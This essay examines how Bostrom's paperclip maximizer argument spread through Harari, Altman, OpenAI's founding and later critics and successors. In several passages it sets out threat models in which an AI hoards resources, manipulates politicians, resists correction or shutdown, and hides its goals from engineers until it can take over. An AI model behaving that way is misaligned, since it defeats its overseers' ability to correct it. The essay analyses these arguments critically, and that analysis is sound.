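Yuval Noah Harari, a historian whose books have sold millions of copies, gives the fullest version in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. He uses the paperclips to connect military history with social media. According to the podcast Thinking On Paper, all three appear in the book's eighth chapter.

Harari takes the military part from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who called war the continuation of policy by other means. A general who wins every battle can still ruin his country if the victories serve no political purpose. *The Alignment Problem* (2026), a blogger's summary of this part of *Nexus*, quotes Harari as saying that Napoleon and George W. Bush both "fell victim to the alignment problem", because their military goals did not match their countries' long-term interests.

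Social media companies made a similar mistake when they set their algorithms to maximize engagement, the time and attention users give to a site. Longer visits let the companies show more advertising. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* describes how angry nonsense crowds out moderate discussion as a result. One of Harari's examples is Myanmar, where Facebook helped spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the army's massacres.

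In the blogger's account, Bostrom's AI is told to maximize paperclip production. It dismantles anything it can use as raw material, builds more factories, manipulates politicians and perhaps mines asteroids. The lesson is that a machine may ignore limits people take for granted, such as obeying the law or not killing anyone. The blogger adds that computers are dangerous because they are powerful, not because they are evil.

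This summary fairly describes how a machine could do harm without malice, and it includes the pursuit of resources. The manipulated politicians are not in Bostrom's factory passage, but they fit his chapter on superpowers. The summary leaves out the machine's reason to protect itself. Like most popular versions, it also treats the problem as an order with unstated limits, so it falls just short of a serious argument.

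Napoleon fits Bostrom's argument less well than the algorithms do. Clausewitz would say that victory is an instrumental goal, which a country wants for the sake of its policy, and that Napoleon came to pursue it for its own sake. Bostrom worries instead about a machine that never loses sight of its final goal and seeks power because power helps achieve it. Napoleon is also a weaker example because his enemies could defeat and exile him, as they did twice.

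The algorithms are better evidence because they are machines and nobody instructed them to promote hatred. Suppose an algorithm predicts that an accurate news report will hold a user's attention for two minutes and an angry rumour will hold it for five. It will show the rumour, even if the rumour is labelled false, because its formula counts only minutes.

The company could change the formula. If it subtracts four minutes from anything its fact-checkers mark as false, the rumour scores one and the report still scores two, so the algorithm switches to the report. The algorithm doesn't resist the change by hiding its plans or copying itself to another server. If the company leaves the formula alone, it's probably because five minutes of attention earn more advertising money than two.

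Harari has good present-day evidence for part of Bostrom's argument, that a powerful system can do great damage by pursuing a target its makers chose carelessly. But Facebook's managers could have corrected their algorithms and had financial reasons not to, whereas the owners of Bostrom's factory would want to stop their machine but couldn't. Facebook's problem calls for laws that change what companies gain from engagement, but those laws would do little about a machine that resists correction. Bostrom thought people had to prevent that resistance before they built the machine.

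## Accounts of the book as an influence on people and companies

Some writers treat *Superintelligence* mainly as an event in the history of technology. They report that powerful people read it and then took AI more seriously, and for that purpose they need only a clause or two about Bostrom's argument. Their account can be accurate about those readers without explaining what frightened them.

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits Bostrom's book with doing more than any other on the subject to move worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious", but argues that a great deal would have to go wrong for the "doom theory" to come true.

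*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile, said that Silicon Valley's elite regarded Bostrom as a sage. His supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides, which helped start the environmental movement. The profile credited Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic life, but not with great originality. It also suggested that the book drew a strong response because AI had just made striking advances. If so, those advances account for some of the influence people attribute to Bostrom.

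### What happened before the book came out

The dates allow a rough check on what the book could have caused.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis and two partners found DeepMind |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| May 2014 | Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warn about superintelligent machines in the *Independent* |
| June 2014 | Musk tells CNBC that he invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, to keep an eye on the technology |
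| July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes *Superintelligence* in Britain |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends it on Twitter |
| January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million for research on AI safety |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman calls it the best thing he has seen on the subject |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others announce OpenAI |

DeepMind was founded before the book came out, so the book cannot have been a reason for founding it. The New Yorker says that Hawking echoed the book's warning, but his article appeared two months before the book. He might have been echoing Bostrom's papers, or his co-authors Russell and Tegmark might have persuaded him. Musk was also worried about AI before the book was published, so his recommendation mostly shows that he thought it stated well what he already believed.

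There is a better case that the book influenced Altman. In his February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. He explained that such a machine could wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. Readers learn more of Bostrom's argument from this short explanation than from a historian's statement that Altman had read him.

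Ten months later Altman helped found an organization to build such machines. He had given Musk a reason in an email that May, which became public during their later legal dispute. He thought humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. He also thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, a concern that did not come from *Superintelligence*.

Altman has also given much of the credit to Yudkowsky, writing in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In the newsletter Transformer's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer similarly writes that Yudkowsky's warnings about powerful AI proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". The reviewer gives the example of a young Greg Brockman, who became another of OpenAI's founders. Yudkowsky had been publishing such warnings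 for more than a decade by 2014, and someone who had read both him and Bostrom might not know which had persuaded them more.

Bostrom's book probably strengthened Altman's worries and gave Musk a respectable source to cite. It is much harder to show that OpenAI would not exist without the book.

### Three histories of AI companies

Three journalists have written popular histories of the AI companies. Each had to explain why people who feared the technology, or said they did, hurried to build it.

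Cade Metz, who covers technology for the *New York Times*, wrote *Genius Makers* (2021) about the researchers behind neural networks. According to the description by its publisher, Penguin Random House, their ideas drove an arms race between Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, while some people believed that China would beat them all. The description names only Musk as OpenAI's founder, although he had several co-founders. This kind of commercial rivalry doesn't depend on Bostrom's premises, because a company will hire an expensive researcher to keep a competitor from doing so, whatever either company thinks about superintelligence.

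Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, puts more weight on character in *Supremacy* (2024). In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, she says "two utopian dreamers", Altman and Hassabis, sparked the AI boom. The opening of the Lithuanian edition, *Dominavimas* (2025), describes them as brilliant, charismatic men with an unrelenting need to achieve. Hassabis risked scientists' ridicule by founding DeepMind and hoped AI would help him make discoveries about the origin of life and the nature of reality.

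According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Supremacy*, Altman thought it was best for humanity if OpenAI created the technology as soon as possible, and this led him to abandon the organization's nonprofit status so that Microsoft could fund it. Bostrom had given similar advice in 2003 but had dropped it by 2014. If Altman got the idea of moving quickly from Bostrom, he either got it from the 2003 paper or read *Superintelligence* and drew the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's.

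Karen Hao began reporting on OpenAI in 2019. According to *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she at first thought its people were the good guys because they had founded a nonprofit, with safety as its core mission, to check more commercial companies. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) explains how she changed her mind.

Big Think summarizes her account of November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days. OpenAI's leaders had split over money. Altman's side argued that only a for-profit company could raise enough to build AGI, while the other side thought private investors would interfere with the mission. But nobody disputed the founding goal of making sure that AGI would benefit humanity and not "destroy or enslave" it.

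This is useful evidence about the book's influence because, if both sides accepted that AGI might destroy humanity, that belief cannot explain why only one side wanted investors. The phrase is a version of Bostrom's conclusion without his premises, and the idea of enslavement does not come from him.

### Using one step of the argument to justify a race

According to Wink (2025), a personal blog post about Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Altman argued that OpenAI should move fast because if it did not race towards superintelligence, China or an incumbent such as Google would.

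The case uses one of Bostrom's six steps, that the first project to succeed may gain a decisive lead. Without the other steps, superintelligence looks like a valuable patent or a powerful weapon, and it makes sense to get it before somebody worse does. But Bostrom also argues that the machine may have goals of its own and resist correction. In that case, it hardly matters which company comes first, because the winner may lose control of what it has built.

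Bostrom discusses such races in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He worries that competing projects will cut back on safety because a rival can catch up while they take precautions. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months of safety work and is 4 months ahead of a rival that will do none. If the laboratory does all the work, the rival finishes 8 months earlier. To stay ahead, the laboratory has to stop the safety work after less than 4 months. If a third competitor is even closer behind, the laboratory has less time still.

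Bostrom favours collaboration and proposes that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders announced a very similar aim, but by starting OpenAI they also added a competitor.

Altman's reasoning makes sense if the race is already under way and the rival really will skip every precaution, because a laboratory that does nearly 4 months of safety work is a better winner than one that does none. It fails if the careful laboratory starts the race or speeds it up. Hao argues, according to Wink, that nobody else could have set off this arms race when OpenAI did. If she is right, OpenAI helped create the danger that its founders gave as a reason for hurrying.

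### Becker on the premises and on the people

Adam Becker, a science journalist, attacks this circle of people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Hendrix (2025) introduced an interview with him, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, by saying that many dangerous and unscientific ideas drive the leaders of Silicon Valley. According to a summary in the Social Science Research Council's *More Everything Forever* entry, their obsessions with escaping death, building "AI tyrants" and growing without limit are about "oligarchic power, not preparing for the future". The entry also quotes praise from Melanie Mitchell, who argued against Bostrom in 2019.

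The title of Becker's third chapter, "Paperclip Golem", links the paperclip maximizer to the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure brought to life as a servant. In some versions, the golem causes havoc by following orders too literally.

At least two of Becker's arguments concern Bostrom's premises. A hostile reviewer at dw2blog says Becker keeps quoting cognitive scientists who think intelligence is too complicated for anyone to worry about AI causing a catastrophe. The reviewer compares this to prehistoric chimpanzees concluding that humans will never be more than odd, hairless apes, because chimpanzees beat humans at various things and no single number measures the difference.

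The chimpanzee example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a complicated thing cannot be dangerous. It is a weaker answer to Robin Hanson's doubt that a single project could outpace the rest of the world, because humans overtook chimpanzees through the efforts of millions of people over a very long time, not through one brilliant human improving itself in a week.

The other argument is about exponential growth. The reviewer complains that Becker treats the fear of uncontrollable AI as if it depended on smooth exponential progress. That criticism would be fair of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who extends such curves decades ahead, but Bostrom doesn't need a smooth curve because his equation allows for other kinds of growth. Bostrom also mostly avoids the word "singularity", Kurzweil's name for the predicted transformation, because he thinks it has picked up techno-utopian associations.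 Showing that progress will be uneven wouldn't damage Bostrom's case, though showing that it will stop well below human level would.

Becker also writes about personalities, and readers have posted several of his passages about Yudkowsky on Goodreads' *More Everything Forever Quotes*. One concerns Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story, whose child hero wants to abolish death and says of world domination, "I prefer to call it world optimisation." Becker finds the hero's goals suspiciously similar to Yudkowsky's own. The passage may be good evidence about how Yudkowsky sees himself, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a machine with a strange goal would try to gather resources.

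According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. By 2001 he was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might prevent humanity from reaching that future. His transhumanism has some bearing on how much he thinks people should sacrifice to avoid extinction, since someone who expects a vast and wonderful future has more to lose, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

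In 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Critics have cited the email ever since. It is a fair reason to be wary of his chapter on whose values a machine should have, but his character has no bearing on whether a machine would resist having its goal changed.

### Bender and Hanna on who benefits

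Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject both the fears and the hopes about AI. The sixth chapter of their book *The AI Con* (2025) is subtitled "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense". Wink (2026) explains in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* that, in their view, the people who promise abundance and the people who predict catastrophe are both too enthusiastic about what the technology will do, and both distract from the harm it is already doing.

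*"The AI Con" Con*, a critical review, sums up Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's view as that AI is mostly useless, with little upside and a massive downside. The reviewer thinks their description of AI would have suited the systems of 2020, and notes that they admit they don't use the technology they discuss.

Even if Bender and Hanna were entirely right about today's chatbots, that would not affect most of Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on an early breakthrough. If chatbots are weak, there might be plenty of time to prepare. That could be a good reason to spend money on present harms first, though Bostrom would answer that safety research may itself take decades. The criticism that Bender and Hanna's picture of chatbots is out of date therefore matters mainly to how urgent the problem is. It weakens their case on that point, because language models have since become much more capable.

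*Beyond the Hype*, an introduction to their book, also asks about AI hype and "whose interests it serves". This is a legitimate historical question. An executive who warns that his company's product could end the world is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Large companies may welcome expensive safety rules that small ones cannot afford. Politicians who spend time on superintelligence have less time for workers whose employers have replaced them with bad chatbots.

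Money is also an important part of explaining why the paperclip argument did so well and how it reached politicians. Rich people took an interest in Bostrom's ideas, and some of the $10 million that Musk gave in 2015 paid for a research centre under Bostrom.

It would still not show whether the argument is sound. A roofer who says that your roof leaks has an interest in selling you a new one. That is a good reason to check the attic, but it doesn't affect whether the beams are wet.

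The interests of people making a claim matter most when nobody else can check the evidence. If a company says that an unreleased model is dangerous but keeps the test results to itself, outsiders have to rely on its honesty, and they should ask what it gains from saying so. The same goes for a survey of conference participants who have built careers on the prospect of intelligent machines. But Bostrom's main premises are in print, and anyone can test them against counterexamples, as Mitchell and Gallow did.

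The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that when a book predicts everyone's death, "the only question that matters" is whether the prediction is correct. The reviewer admits being tempted to write about an author or a cultural moment instead. That priority is right for readers deciding whether to be afraid, but it is too narrow for those who want to know why so many people are afraid.

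Companies that sell AI can profit from exaggerating its power, but also from calling it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading companies to abandon their plans, so their warnings are unlikely to be advertising for those companies, although the warnings may sell books.

### A similar conclusion without the paperclips

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the nearest thing to a popular successor to *Superintelligence*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes its three parts as the basic case for danger, a fictional example of how disaster might happen, and proposals for what to do. On LessWrong, the critic jdp points out in *jdp reviews iabied* that the word "paperclip" appears nowhere in the book. Nina Panickssery replies that the book makes the same argument in different words, because at its core it is still about an AI that steers the world towards something "as meaningless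 to us as paperclips".

Yudkowsky had good reason to drop the word, since he thought readers had mistaken the example for a story about a bad instruction. The example's familiarity was another problem. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was written by someone with a background in social science and national security who, before reading the book, associated "existential" risk mainly with the paperclip maximizer and found the whole idea exotic and far-fetched.

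The new examples are about goals that nobody chose. In one, an alien who knows what prehistoric humans ate tries to guess what their descendants will like, and fails to predict ice cream. As in Chivers's comparison with natural selection, people's tastes stopped matching the needs that had produced them. The authors expect training to work similarly. Engineers reward an AI for being helpful, and it ends up wanting something that went along with helpfulness during training but no longer does later. The supplement to that chapter is called *You Don’t Get What You Train For*.

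This corrects the factory story and is closer to Bostrom's 2003 paper, where the goal came from a mistake.

The rest of the reasoning follows Bostrom's steps fairly closely. *Learning to Want* uses "want" to mean only that an AI reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything. *Its Favorite Things* argues that humans "aren’t the most efficient solution to almost any problem", so an AI would have little reason to keep them. In the supplement, *We’d Lose* lists the topics of the following chapter, including how long a superintelligence would need to develop a decisive technological advantage. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

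But the new examples have to support a stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis, which is only that a brilliant machine could have a worthless goal. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods will very probably produce such a machine. Human evolution is a single case, and it differs from training in ways that might matter. Nobody was checking the results of natural selection and correcting for a taste for ice cream, whereas engineers can test a model and retrain it, at least until it is good enough at hiding its goals.

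Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. The long supplement only partly answers this criticism, because Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the entire core argument.

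The misunderstanding persisted even without the paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares's book has no paperclip factory, and its bird-like aliens who care deeply about prime numbers should make it hard to imagine that anybody assigned the goal. Yet Dineen's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a summary for a university course, mentions the birds and then says that a machine's "ultimate goal is to be efficient and maximize output", which sounds like a machine running a paperclip factory. For Yudkowsky and Soares, efficiency is only a means to whatever strange goal the machine has.
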